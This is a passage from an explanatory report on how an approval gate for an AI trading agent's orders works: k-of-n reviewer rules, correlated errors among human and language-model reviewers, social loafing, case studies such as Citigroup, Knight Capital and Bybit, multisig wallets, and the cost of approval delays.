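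They also suggested choosing between the two rules by looking only at split decisions. With two reviewers, the rules give the same result unless one reviewer approves and the other rejects. On an average day, the example desk holds 20 orders, of which 0.6 are harmful and 19.4 are sound. Two independent reviewers would split on 48% of the harmful orders and 9.5% of the sound ones, or about 0.29 and 1.84 orders a day. Letting split orders through is therefore worthwhile only if approving a harmful order costs less than about 6.4 times as much as rejecting a sound one.

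### Choosing a rule from the cost of each error

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the analysis to every k of n rule. The best k depends on how likely reviewers are to approve a bad project and to reject a good one. It also depends on how the share of bad projects times the loss from accepting one compares with the share of good projects times the gain from accepting one. A simple majority is best when the two error rates are equal and the two products are equal. The rule should become stricter as bad projects become more common or cause larger losses. A larger committee should also require more approvals, though not one more for each person added.

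Suppose a miss costs the example desk $1,000 on average. A false rejection might cost $20 if the desk can easily make the trade later, or $100 if the opportunity has usually gone. Under the 3 of 3 rule, the desk would have 0.038 misses (6.4% of 0.6) and 2.77 false rejections (14.3% of 19.4) a day. At $20 per false rejection, the misses would cost $38 a day and the false rejections $55, or about $94 in total when added before rounding.

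| Approval rule | Misses per day | False rejections per day | Daily cost if a false rejection costs $20 | Daily cost if it costs $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.24 | 0.97 | $259 | $337 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.47 | 0.002 | $470 | $471 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.21 | 0.14 | $214 | $225 |
| 2 of 2 | 0.10 | 1.89 | $134 | $285 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.04 | 2.77 | $94 | $315 |

With these error rates, 3 of 3 is the cheapest rule when a miss costs more than about 15 times as much as a false rejection, and 2 of 3 is cheapest when a miss costs between about half and 15 times as much. The desk only needs to estimate the costs well enough to know which range applies. It could use 3 of 3 for the first purchase of an unfamiliar stock and 2 of 3 for an addition to a familiar holding.

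The table leaves out the reviewers' time. At 20 orders a day and a minute per review, three reviewers spend an hour a day in total, while one spends 20 minutes. A small desk may prefer 2 of 2 for this reason, even though one of the three-person rules always has a lower error cost.

Choosing k by cost also worked when the reviewers were language models. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four kinds of yes-or-no check, such as whether a program was correct. Choosing k from the costs reduced the average loss by about 13% compared with a simple majority, and by about 16% when the choice also allowed for the models' tendency to make the same mistakes.

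### Shared blind spots

Reviewers who read the same card aren't independent, because a wrong figure on it can mislead all of them. They may also share a gap in their training or a mistaken belief about the market.

Suppose 20% of harmful orders look sound to every reviewer, perhaps because a data feed is wrong. Each reviewer independently catches 75% of the rest, and so still catches 60% of all harmful orders (0.8 × 0.75). The chance that a harmful order passes is now 0.2 plus 0.8 times the result of the earlier formula with p = 0.25.

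| Approval rule | Harmful orders that pass, independent reviewers | Harmful orders that pass, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 78.4% | 66.3% |
| 2 of 3 | 35.2% | 32.5% |
| 3 of 3 | 6.4% | 21.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 1.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 of 10 | 0.01% | 20.0% |

Adding reviewers can't bring the figure below 20%. The two looser rules do slightly better than before, but only because the remaining harmful orders are easier to catch in this model. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reports that different patterns of shared error can give very different majority results even when the correlation between each pair of voters is the same.

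In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that if voters judge independently and are each right more than half the time, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved that when voters share the same evidence, the chance of a correct majority instead approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading, which is usually below 100%. In their example, the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. A bigger jury would interpret the hair better but still convict the wrong person.

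Hiding reviewers' votes from each other doesn't solve this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never influence one another can still cast correlated votes because they share evidence, concepts or methods, or work in the same noisy room.

Shared blind spots also make unanimous approval less reassuring. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) shows that each independent check multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by a fixed amount. At the example desk, a reviewer approves 95% of sound orders and 40% of harmful ones, so each approval multiplies the odds that an order is sound by about 2.4. Those odds start at 32 to 1 for a held order and rise to 433 to 1 after three independent approvals, but to only about 130 to 1 when the reviewers have the shared blind spot.

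A desk might add language models as cheap extra reviewers, but they often make the same mistakes as one another. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time.

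Kohli estimated the number of independent votes that the panel was worth with this formula, in which r is the average correlation between two judges' errors:

```
effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)
```

Nine judges whose errors correlate at r = 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The figure for human annotators was 5.8, so their mistakes overlapped less on this task.

Replacing the older models on Kohli's panel, such as GPT-4o, with better ones may not fix the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one group of benchmarks, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. Running the same model several times is even worse. Li and Hai found that its errors were almost perfectly correlated from one run to the next.

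In Li and Hai's mathematical model, each vote depends partly on a factor common to all the voters and partly on the individual. Adding voters averages out the individual part but leaves the common part. Even with an unlimited number of voters, the error rate of a majority can't fall below:

```
floor = Φ( −Φ⁻¹(c) / √ρ )
```

Here c is the chance that one voter is right, ρ is the correlation in this model, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Li and Hai measured a correlation of about 0.6 between open models from different families. If the example desk's reviewers were that correlated, majority voting would let through at least 37% of harmful orders however many reviewers there were, which is only slightly better than the 40% for one person. Nobody has measured this correlation among people who approve trades, so the 37% illustrates a risk rather than predicting how a real desk would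 perform.

Correlation matters most for the rare case in which everyone is wrong. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated 14 advisers who were each right 70% of the time. The chance that all 14 were wrong rose from about 1 in 20 million if they were independent to about 1 in 67 at a correlation of 0.5. Kaniovski (2008) proved that when jurors' votes are positively correlated, enlarging the jury can make it less accurate until it reaches a certain size.

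### Voting at once, in turn or by veto

Three reviewers can look at an order at the same time, or each can wait until the previous one has approved it. If they judge independently, a 3 of 3 rule passes the same orders either way, but reviewing in sequence saves work because the first rejection ends the process. The saving is small at the example desk, which would need about 56 reviews a day instead of 60, because reviewers approve most orders. A 2 of 3 rule saves more, because the desk can ask two people first and consult the third only if they disagree, which takes about 42 reviews a day. Reviewing in sequence usually takes longer, however.

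Changing the rule may also change how people judge. Sah and Stiglitz (1985) calculated that rational decision-makers would set a stricter standard if their approval was enough on its own than if they knew someone else also had to approve. The example desk's 40% and 95% would therefore probably shift with the rule, even if reviewers put in just as much effort when others were also checking.

Sah and Stiglitz later identified a case in which reviewers do best to vote according to their own impressions, whatever the rule. In this case, each reviewer forms only a yes-or-no impression, which is right more than half the time for both good and bad projects. The desk's invented figures meet these conditions, but real reviewers have degrees of doubt and can decide how much to tolerate.

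Under a veto rule, the order goes out unless a reviewer objects. If everyone answers, this is the same as requiring 3 of 3 to approve. But when approval is asynchronous, some reviewers won't see the request in time. If each has a 70% chance of seeing it and a 60% chance of rejecting a harmful order they see, each stops only 42% of harmful orders, and 19.5% get past all three, about three times as many as under 3 of 3. For orders that need approval, a missing response should never count as approval.

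### Giving reviewers different tasks

Three people who all check the same facts are likely to miss the same faults. A desk can instead have the trader check the stock, quantity and price, the portfolio manager check the reason for the trade, and the risk officer check the resulting holding. Sah and Stiglitz observed that organizations often evaluate projects similarly, first on technical grounds, then on financial and finally on strategic grounds.

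Suppose each specialist catches 90% of the faults in their own area and 10% of those elsewhere. If the three kinds of fault are equally common, each specialist catches only 37% of harmful orders, compared with 60% for each of the desk's reviewers in the earlier example. But under a 3 of 3 rule, only 8.1% of harmful orders pass (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9), close to the 6.4% for three independent generalists.

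A majority rule would work badly when each reviewer specializes in a different kind of fault. If only 2 of 3 reviewers had to approve an order, 82.8% of harmful orders would pass, because the two who weren't looking for the fault would outvote the one who was. Each specialist therefore needs a veto, and a deputy in case they are away. Faults outside every specialist's area remain a weakness, since 73% of them would pass even if all three reviewers had to approve.

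Specialists should also use different sources where possible, so that a single bad feed can't mislead them all.

Some rules combine a required role with a choice of people, such as the risk officer plus either of two traders. With the desk's original error rates and independent reviewers, this example rule passes 25.6% of harmful orders and 94.8% of sound ones, both between the rates for 2 of 3 and 3 of 3. Sah and Stiglitz noted that a well-chosen combination of subcommittees can do at least as well as a single committee of the same size. They suspected that simple committees are common because they cope better when conditions change.

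### Wallets that enforce the rule in code

Some crypto wallets build a k of n rule into the payment itself. Normally, one private key, a long secret number, controls a wallet by signing its transactions. A multi-signature wallet has several keys and requires a set number of signatures. If it requires two, the blockchain rejects any transaction with only one. On Ethereum, a program stored on the blockchain makes this check, so nobody can get around it by changing the desk's software. An ordinary stockbroker doesn't know the desk's approval rule and will accept an order from anyone who has the gate's key.

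The wallet counts keys rather than people, though, so one person with two keys can satisfy a 2 of 3 rule alone. If an AI agent holds one key and signs everything it proposes, a 2 of 3 wallet needs approval from only one of the two people who hold the other keys. At the example desk's error rates, 64% of harmful transactions would then pass.

Safe, whose wallet software Bybit was using at the time of the 2025 theft, has published instructions for setting up a wallet that an AI agent shares with a person. The agent's transactions need the person's signature as well as its own, so the person's approval can't be skipped, but there is still only one reviewer. No public figures are known on how many bad transactions people stop this way.

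Requiring more signatures would probably not have prevented the Bybit theft, because the extra signers would have seen the same false display. A better safeguard is for at least one signer to decode the transaction on a separate device, with software from a different supplier, and compare the result with what the others see.

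## Why shared responsibility weakens review

People often read an order less carefully when colleagues are also reading it. The comparison of approval rules left this out by assuming that Ana, Ben and Carla each read as carefully as they would alone. Sharing a review can weaken it in three ways. Each person may expect a colleague to answer, so that nobody does, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility or the bystander effect. People may answer but check less thoroughly because others are checking too, which is called social loafing. Or a reviewer may learn that a colleague has approved the order and rely on that approval instead of the evidence.

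The approval rule affects whether reviewers are more likely to ignore a request or to approve it without reading it carefully. If one approval out of three is enough, any reviewer can ignore the request and hope that someone else deals with it. If all three must approve, one person's silence blocks the order, so each reviewer has to answer, but each can still rely on the others to read the request carefully.

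### When a request goes to everyone

Engineers at Meta need at least one colleague to accept a change before they can add it to the company's code, which is a 1 of n rule. They can send the change to a whole team instead of one person. In *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023), Rigby, Rogers and colleagues suspected that members of these teams were waiting for each other to review the change.

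An experiment on code review split 12,500 engineers into two equal groups. In one group, review requests to a team worked as before. In the other, software also assigned each request to one person, picked at random from the three it ranked as most suitable. Naming a person cut the time that code changes spent in review by 11.6%. Reviewers looked at each change for about as long as before, and changes that already had a named reviewer did not slow down.

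The trial measured speed and viewing time, not the number of bugs found, so it doesn't show that a named reviewer is more careful. Part of the gain may come from sending the request to someone who knew the code. The effect is also modest. If it carried over to a trading desk, an approval that used to take 20 minutes would take just under 18.

A group does have an advantage in numbers. Suppose a named reviewer answers a request within ten minutes 70% of the time. If three people get the same request and respond independently, the chance that at least one answers in that time is lower than 70% only if each person's chance falls below 33%.

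In August 2012, a software fault cost Knight Capital more than $460 million. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and no second technician reviewed the work, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). From about 8:01 on the morning of the failure, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the order router and described an error involving the old code. Nobody acted on these warnings before the market opened at 9:30.

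The SEC found that Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and that staff generally didn't review them. Nothing in its order shows that anyone read one and left it to a colleague. Although the case resembles diffusion of responsibility, it is more likely that reading the emails was nobody's job. A person with that job would have had almost an hour and a half to find the fault.

After the market opened, Knight's senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account. The monitoring screen didn't show the account's $2 million limit, and the firm had no procedure for handling incidents.

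### Two people watching the same machine

Social loafing is harder to notice than a reviewer's failure to respond, because every reviewer still answers. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) measured social loafing in a simulated chemical plant control room. Thirty-six people, nearly all students, did three jobs at once. One was to check an automatic system that displayed its diagnosis of a reaction chamber, such as a high temperature, and the action it was about to take. A full check required opening two readings.

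Some participants worked alone. Others learned that a partner at the next workstation was checking the same system and that only their joint result would count. A partition separated the partners, and they were not allowed to talk.

| Who was checking | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 |
| One person with a partner | 85 |
| Both partners together | 125 |

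The pairs' lead over people working alone was not statistically significant, but the experiment had too few participants to rule out a small benefit. If both partners had checked as often as someone working alone, and independently of each other, they would have covered about 137 diagnoses. The pairs therefore got about half the gain a second person could have brought. Most of their lead came in the first eight minutes of the 48-minute session. After that, people working alone checked slightly more and people with partners slightly less.

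The automatic system never failed in that experiment, so the experiment measured how often people checked the system, not how many errors they caught. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two further experiments that included failures. People who shared the monitoring and expected results only for the team as a whole found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even the two partners' combined results were no better than those of one person working alone.

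Another group in those experiments also shared the monitoring but expected feedback on their individual performance. Individually, they found about as many failures as people working alone, and their teams did better than a single person. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) had reported a similar result with 46 people. The feedback was due only after the task, so expecting it was enough to change how people worked.

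Traders have more at stake than students in a laboratory, which may reduce loafing. But they also review orders for months, whereas the longer of these trends had only 48 minutes to develop.

### Relying on an earlier approval

When reviewers work in sequence, the later ones see fewer harmful orders because the earlier ones have removed some. At the example desk, about one in 33 orders Ana reviews is harmful. If Ben sees only the orders she approves, one in 78 of his is harmful. Carla, who sees only the orders both have approved, gets one harmful order in 183, or about one every ten trading days. After weeks of finding nothing, Carla could reasonably conclude that her colleagues are reliable and that her own review adds little.

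Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, proposed that people in a backup role adjust their effort according to how reliable they think the rest of the system is. Cymek and Manzey tested the idea in 2022 with two people who checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) summarizes their finding that when the second checker could see that the first made almost no mistakes, the second checked less often as time went on and missed more of the remaining defects than people who checked alone.

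The same happens when the first checker is a machine. In the main experiment of *Lean back or lean in?*, 42 students searched pictures of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, while others received boards on which a robot had already marked defects. The robot marked every defect in the first three rounds and missed five in the last. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, compared with 3.3 for people working after the robot.

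Both groups uncovered almost all of each board, took their time and rated their effort as high. They seem to have looked in the right places but paid less attention. A desk therefore can't detect this problem by recording how long reviewers spend on an order or by asking them how hard they tried. Reviewers will probably also relax if a language model checks the orders first and is nearly always right.

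Deference can remove most of the benefit of a second reviewer. Suppose Ana and Ben must both approve an order, and each independently catches 60% of harmful ones. Then 16% of harmful orders get through. If Ben catches only 30% once he knows that Ana has approved, 28% get through, and if he always follows her, 40% do.

### Two payments at Citigroup

Two well-known errors at Citigroup got past several people, but neither is a clear case of loafing.

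In August 2020, Citibank meant to pass on $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. Its software could process the payment only if staff entered it as though Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and then diverted the principal to an internal account. According to the federal trial court's 2021 opinion, diverting the money required entries in three fields, but the employee who set up the payment filled in only one. A second person checked the payment and a third approved it. All three believed that one field was enough, and the bank sent the lenders almost $900 million.

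The software warned that money would leave the bank, but it didn't give the amount, and some money was supposed to leave. The email asking for final approval also stated that the principal was going to the internal account, and the approver repeated this in the reply.

Some lenders refused to return about $500 million. The trial court let them keep it, but that ruling was later overturned (Dickinson Law, *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly*, 2022). Citibank settled with all ten remaining lenders in December 2022 (Law360, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*).

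The final approver may have relied on the email, but the main cause was that all three reviewers had the same mistaken belief about the software. A fourth reviewer who shared it would probably have approved the payment too. Someone who saw only the total leaving the bank and the $7.8 million in the instructions could have caught the error without knowing anything about the three fields.

In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’* (Gandel and Franklin, 2025) draws on an internal report and people familiar with the event. Screening for possible sanctions violations had blocked four small payments, which remained stuck after the bank cleared them. An employee entered them by hand on a rarely used backup screen, where the amount field already contained 15 zeros. The employee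 didn't delete the zeros, and a second official assigned to check the entry didn't notice them.

A problem with the bank's balances led a third employee to the error 90 minutes after it reached the account. Staff took several more hours to reverse it. No money left the bank, and Citigroup told Lake (2025, *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning*) that it could not have made a payment of that size.

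Nobody has published an explanation of why the second official missed the error. Anna Kooi of the accounting firm Wipfli suggested to Lake that the cause could be poor training, badly set alert thresholds or complacency. The two people who missed it had dealt with the payment itself, while the third employee caught it by looking at the payment's effect on the accounts. The bank had ten near misses of at least $1 billion that year and 13 the year before, according to Gandel and Franklin.

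### Where a second checker does help

The evidence against second checkers is mixed. Much of the best research comes from hospitals, many of which require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient gets them.

In a randomized trial published in March 2026, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepared and gave simulated doses with planted errors. Each nurse worked both under a single-check rule and in a pair whose members had to check separately. The pairs caught 77.7% of the errors, and single checks caught 66.3%.

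| Nurses' experience | Errors caught, single check | Errors caught, independent double check |
|---|---|---|
| Under five years | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| Five years or more | 63.2% | 82.5% |
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |

The experienced nurses account for the whole gain. The drop among the less experienced nurses could be due to chance, but there was other evidence that they loafed, since they caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Reviewers can apparently rely on a colleague who checks after them as well as on one who checked before.

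If two nurses each caught 66.3% of the errors independently, together they would catch 88.6%. The real pairs achieved about half of that improvement, much like the pairs in the control room. Loafing may not explain the whole shortfall, since some errors are probably hard for everyone to spot. The double check also took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

*A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that two nurses caught more errors than one in a simulation, although many still got through. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older study that recorded 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double checks and 2.98 with single checks. The rate was 29% lower with double checks, but the difference was only about one error per 1,160 medicines, and the researchers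 doubted that it mattered in practice.

Double checks seem to catch some kinds of error better than others. NursingCenter's *Lit Review of Independent Double Checks* (2019) describes a study in which they caught the wrong vial more often than single checks did. They also caught more errors in complicated doses based on a patient's weight, but the difference was not statistically significant. A second reviewer may therefore be more useful for noticing the wrong company on an order than for finding a flaw in a long calculation.

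Results from real wards are less encouraging. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Most of the double checks were "primed", meaning the second nurse already knew what the first had found or expected. These primed checks reduced neither the number nor the severity of errors compared with single checks. The comparison wasn't randomized, and hospitals often require double checks for the riskiest medicines, so it may understate the benefit. But a second person's signature doesn't prove that an independent check took place, a point that *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* also makes.

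The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found only 13 studies, most of them observational and of very uneven quality. The evidence in favor of groups is firmer in medical diagnosis. *Collaboration during the diagnostic decision making process* (Kämmer, 2023) cites studies in which pairs and larger groups outperformed individuals, partly because they can draw on more knowledge. When a trading desk reviews whether a purchase makes sense, the task is closer to diagnosis than when it checks the quantity, which is more like checking a dose.

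### The example desk with less careful reviewers

A 25% reduction, as in Cymek's 2018 experiments, would lower each reviewer's catch rate at the example desk from 60% to 45%. A more pessimistic assumption is that sharing the work halves the 60% rate to 30%. The table uses the same k-of-n formula as before and assumes that reviewers still err independently.

| Approval rule | Harmful orders that pass if each reviewer catches 60% | If each catches 45% | If each catches 30% |
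|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 78.4% | 90.9% | 97.3% |
| 2 of 3 | 35.2% | 57.5% | 78.4% |
| 2 of 2 | 16% | 30.3% | 49% |
| 3 of 3 | 6.4% | 16.6% | 34.3% |

If each reviewer's catch rate is halved, requiring all three to approve lets through 34.3% of harmful orders. That is little better than the 40% that one careful reviewer lets through, and it takes up to three times the work. With the smaller reduction, requiring all three to approve still stops far more harmful orders than one reviewer does.

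The 2 of 3 rule is much more sensitive to inattention. It does worse than a single careful reviewer once each person's catch rate falls below about 57%, compared with 37% for 2 of 2 and 26% for 3 of 3, so a barely noticeable loss of attention cancels its benefit. This weakens the earlier case for using 2 of 3 on additions to familiar holdings, where reviewers are probably least alert.

Careless reviewers also reject fewer sound orders, which recovers some of the cost. Suppose the false rejection rate halves as well, to 2.5% per person. If a miss costs $1,000 and a false rejection costs $20, the 3 of 3 rule would cost the desk about $234 a day, compared with $94 if all three reviewers were careful and $259 for one careful reviewer.

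The loss may grow as a desk adds people. Cymek and colleagues describe a model by the political scientist Scott Sagan in which each additional person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. Teams of two or three still do better than one person, but larger teams eventually do worse. If all reviewers at the desk had to approve an order, and each added reviewer lowered everyone's catch rate by 15 percentage points, two reviewers would work best, letting through 30.3% of harmful orders, compared with 34.3% for three and 52.2% for four.

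### Making each person's check count

Individual feedback has the best experimental support of the possible remedies. The approval gate already records each vote under the reviewer's login, so the desk can tell reviewers in advance that they will get a personal record of the harmful orders they approved. The record should also include the sound orders they rejected, or a reviewer could get a perfect record by rejecting everything.

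Such a record will be a poor measure of skill at first, because only about 12 harmful orders reach the gate in 20 trading days. A reviewer who catches 60% of them would stop about seven, and one who catches 30% would stop about four. Luck can easily hide or reverse that difference. Harmless test orders can provide more data. But even an imprecise record may help, because people in the experiments worked harder when they expected feedback, before they had received any.

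To keep requests from going unanswered, the gate can assign each one to a single reviewer, who has to decide it or explicitly hand it to someone else. Every error message that the desk's software sends to a shared address should be assigned in the same way. The assigned person has to be suitable as well as available. In another trial at Meta, with 28,000 engineers, Rigby and colleagues ranked potential reviewers partly by workload. When the software ranked a less busy but unsuitable person first, engineers picked someone further down the list.

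If several people must approve, though, naming an owner for the whole order could encourage the others to relax. Dividing the check among them by specialty is safer. *Lean back or lean in?* reviews research finding that people loaf more when their contributions duplicate each other and nobody can tell who contributed what. Giving each person a separate task removes both conditions. It also changes what an approval means, so the desk should tell reviewers that they are not there just to share the blame. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* reports that many nurses see double checks mainly as a way to share responsibility.

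Hiding votes until everyone has answered keeps reviewers from following an earlier approval, unless the sequence of requests reveals the votes. If the gate applies a 3 of 3 rule and asks Ben only after Ana has approved, he can infer her vote from receiving the request. The gate should therefore ask all three reviewers at once, although this takes slightly more reviews. If it applies a 2 of 3 rule and asks Carla only when the other two disagree, she will know that the order is doubtful and that her vote decides it. That should make her more careful, as long as the gate doesn't show who voted which way.

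Reviewers still need to share facts. If Ana knows that the company reports its results tonight, the gate should let her add this to the card for everyone while keeping her vote hidden. Hiding votes doesn't prevent loafing, though. The partners in the control room couldn't see each other's work, and each still checked less than people working alone.

None of these experiments tested written reasons. A reason makes a person's contribution identifiable, which should reduce loafing, but reviewers can soon learn to type "looks fine" every time. Even a specific reason can be worthless if the reviewer copies it from the request, as the final approver of the Revlon payment did. The gate could instead require reviewers to enter a figure that the card doesn't show, such as the day's total purchases in the broker's own app. If three reviewers each spent 30 seconds on this for 20 orders a day, it would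 take half an hour in total, so the desk may want to require it only for first purchases and the largest orders.

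## What delay costs and how to limit it

Asking three people about an order usually takes longer than asking one, and the price keeps moving while the desk waits. The cost of the delay depends on how fast people answer, the kind of order, and what the gate does if nobody answers.

### Where the time goes

Each reviewer has to notice the request, read it and decide, and the gate holds the order until the remaining votes arrive. Noticing is usually the slow part. The volunteers in the approval-screen study took well under a minute per decision, but the requests were already in front of them. At Interactive Brokers, orders drafted by a client's AI await the client's approval in a tab called AI Instructions, according to FinTech Global's *Interactive Brokers launches agentic trading via Claude*. If the client doesn't open the tab until evening, almost all of the delay passes before they see the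 order.

The gate should log when it sent each request, when each reviewer opened it and when they voted. This separates the time taken to notice a request from the time taken to read it, which matters because louder alerts shorten only the first and a clearer card shortens only the second. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends a similar split when a person takes over from an agent, between the time to acknowledge the handover and the time to gain competent control.

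The wait for the last required vote depends on the approval rule. Suppose each reviewer at the example desk takes 20 minutes on average to answer, independently of the others, and is equally likely to answer in any minute until they do. With three reviewers, the first answer takes 20/3 minutes on average. The second takes another 20/2, because two reviewers remain, and the third takes another 20.

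| Answers needed | Average wait | Chance of having them within 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One named reviewer | 20 minutes | 78% |
| Any one of three | 6.7 minutes | 99% |
| Any two of three | 16.7 minutes | 87% |
| All three, asked at once | 36.7 minutes | 47% |
| All three, asked in turn | 60 minutes | 19% |

The 2 of 3 rule is slightly slower than the table shows. The first two reviewers to answer disagree on 9.5% of sound orders, and the gate then has to wait for the third answer, which adds about two minutes to the average wait. Real waits may also be longer, because colleagues attend the same meetings and sleep at the same hours.

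### When the queue fills up

Requests also wait for each other. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula to a team that checks AI output one task at a time:

```
average wait in the queue = ρ / (1 − ρ)  ×  (1 + c²) / 2  ×  m
```

Here m is the average review time, ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, and c is the standard deviation of review times divided by their average. If a review takes one minute on average and c is 1, orders arriving at 30 an hour wait an average of one minute before review. At 54 orders an hour the average wait is nine minutes, and at 57 it is 19. At 60 the queue grows without limit.

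A few difficult orders lengthen the wait for all the others. Suppose 95% of reviews take 30 seconds and 5% take 10.5 minutes. The average review still takes one minute, but at 48 orders an hour the wait rises from 4 minutes to 11.5.

The example desk holds only 20 orders a day for approval, which keeps each reviewer busy about 5% of the time. The danger is a sudden market fall, when a day's worth of requests can arrive in 15 minutes. Adding reviewers doesn't shorten the wait under a 3 of 3 rule, because every reviewer still reads every order, but it does if each order needs only one approval and goes to whichever reviewer is free. By the formula in *SARC* (2026), a framework for building rules into AI agents, three people sharing 54 orders an hour would cut the nine-minute wait to about two seconds, provided all three are at their screens.

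A long queue can also make reviews worse. Bartolucci and Vivo show mathematically that a reviewer who wants to keep work moving should respond to congestion by checking fewer outputs and spending less time on each. The result assumes an idealized reviewer, but it suggests that waits at a trading desk could be short on a busy day because reviewers are skipping some orders and rushing through others.

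### Turning minutes into dollars

A stock's annual volatility is the standard deviation of its returns over a year. If price changes in separate periods are independent, the standard deviation grows with the square root of time:

```
standard deviation = annual volatility × √(minutes waited / 98,280)
```

The 98,280 is the number of trading minutes in a year (252 days of 390 minutes). For a stock with 30% annual volatility, the typical price move over half an hour is about 0.52%, or about $520 on a $100,000 order. About two times in three, the price will end the half hour within that distance of where it began.

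When the wait is uncertain, the desk can put the average wait into the same formula. On a $100,000 order, the standard deviation is $247 if the desk needs any one of three answers, $391 if it needs two and $579 if it needs all three. Requiring the third answer more than doubles the average wait but raises the risk by only about half. On the 60-share XYZ order, worth $3,000, the risk from a half-hour wait is about $16, far less than the $1,000 the desk assumes a miss costs.

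These amounts measure risk, not expected loss. If the price is as likely to fall as to rise, waiting to buy saves money as often as it costs money. Waiting loses money on average when the agent can predict the price. If the stocks it wants to buy tend to rise 0.1% in the next half hour, a half-hour delay costs about $100 on a $100,000 order.

Traders measure such costs by implementation shortfall, the gap between the price when someone decided to trade and the price obtained. In an example from Hasbrouck (2015), a trader decides to buy 10,000 shares at $20.035 and pays an average of $20.067, so the shortfall is 3.2 cents a share, or $320. Hasbrouck writes that the starting price is usually the price when the trader decides or when the order is submitted. With an approval gate, those two times can be an hour apart. The desk should use the price when the agent proposes the order, or its figures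 will omit the cost of waiting for approval. It should also count orders that expired or never filled.

An older survey, Economides and Schwartz's *Equity Trading Practices and Market Structure*, found that most traders at American institutions usually had more than a day to complete an order, and that many delayed on purpose to get a better price. If an agent's reason for buying will still hold next week, waiting an hour for approval probably costs very little.

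Prices are also more volatile and trading costs higher near the open and the close than at midday, according to a study by Garvey and Wu that PLANSPONSOR summarizes. A desk could therefore have its agent draft routine purchases in the morning and ask the reviewers to approve them before lunch. The formula doesn't cover overnight waits, when news can move the price while the market is closed. AllPath's median wait of 8.8 hours was longer than a trading day.

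### Why late orders fill when the price has turned

A limit price caps the cost of a late purchase, but it also affects which purchases go through. Suppose the agent proposes to buy at $50.10 or less while the stock trades at $50.00, and the reviewers approve half an hour later. At 30% volatility, there is a 35% chance that the price has passed $50.10 and the order doesn't fill at once. In those cases, the stock has risen by an average of 0.55%. In the other 65% of cases, the order fills, and the stock has fallen by an average of 0.30%.

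The desk therefore completes every purchase where the price fell during the wait and misses most of those where it rose. When the price falls, the desk pays less, but if bad news caused the fall, the price may keep falling. And if the agent is good at spotting stocks that are about to rise, its best picks are the most likely to rise above the limit during the wait.

Orders already waiting at an exchange have the same problem. If a desk offers to buy at $50.00 and the price drops below that, its order has certainly filled, because every order to buy at $50.00 must fill first. If the price rises instead, the order may stay unfilled. Albers, Cucuringu and colleagues (2025), in *To Make, or to Take, That Is the Question*, placed 232,897 small limit orders in a bitcoin market in one week. One second after a fill, the price had moved against the order by an average of 0.06 to 1.16 hundredths of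 a percent (at most about $12 on $100,000), depending on the order's place in the queue and the number of orders on each side. *Market Simulation under Adverse Selection* (2024) reports that most fills in several other markets also show an immediate loss.

*The Limit Order Effect* (Linnainmaa, 2005) found that institutions earn large profits by trading against households' out-of-date limit orders. On days when prices fall, institutions sell to households, making individuals net buyers. *Do Limit Orders Alter Inferences about Investor Performance and Behavior?* (Linnainmaa, 2010) used the records of every individual investor in Finland and found that limit orders explained much of these investors' poor returns after trading.

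Limit orders can still be cheaper. Anand, Samadi and colleagues (2026), in *Retail Limit Orders*, studied 27 million orders from customers of 19 American brokers in May 2020. Limit orders cost about 0.1% less than comparable orders for immediate execution, even after counting the missed gains on those that never filled. About 60% to 65% of the limit orders filled, and many stayed open for an hour or more. These customers could cancel an order without asking anyone. A desk should let its agent do the same, which is one reason canceling a purchase, like other actions that reduce risk, skips the approval queue.

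### Approvals that outlast the facts

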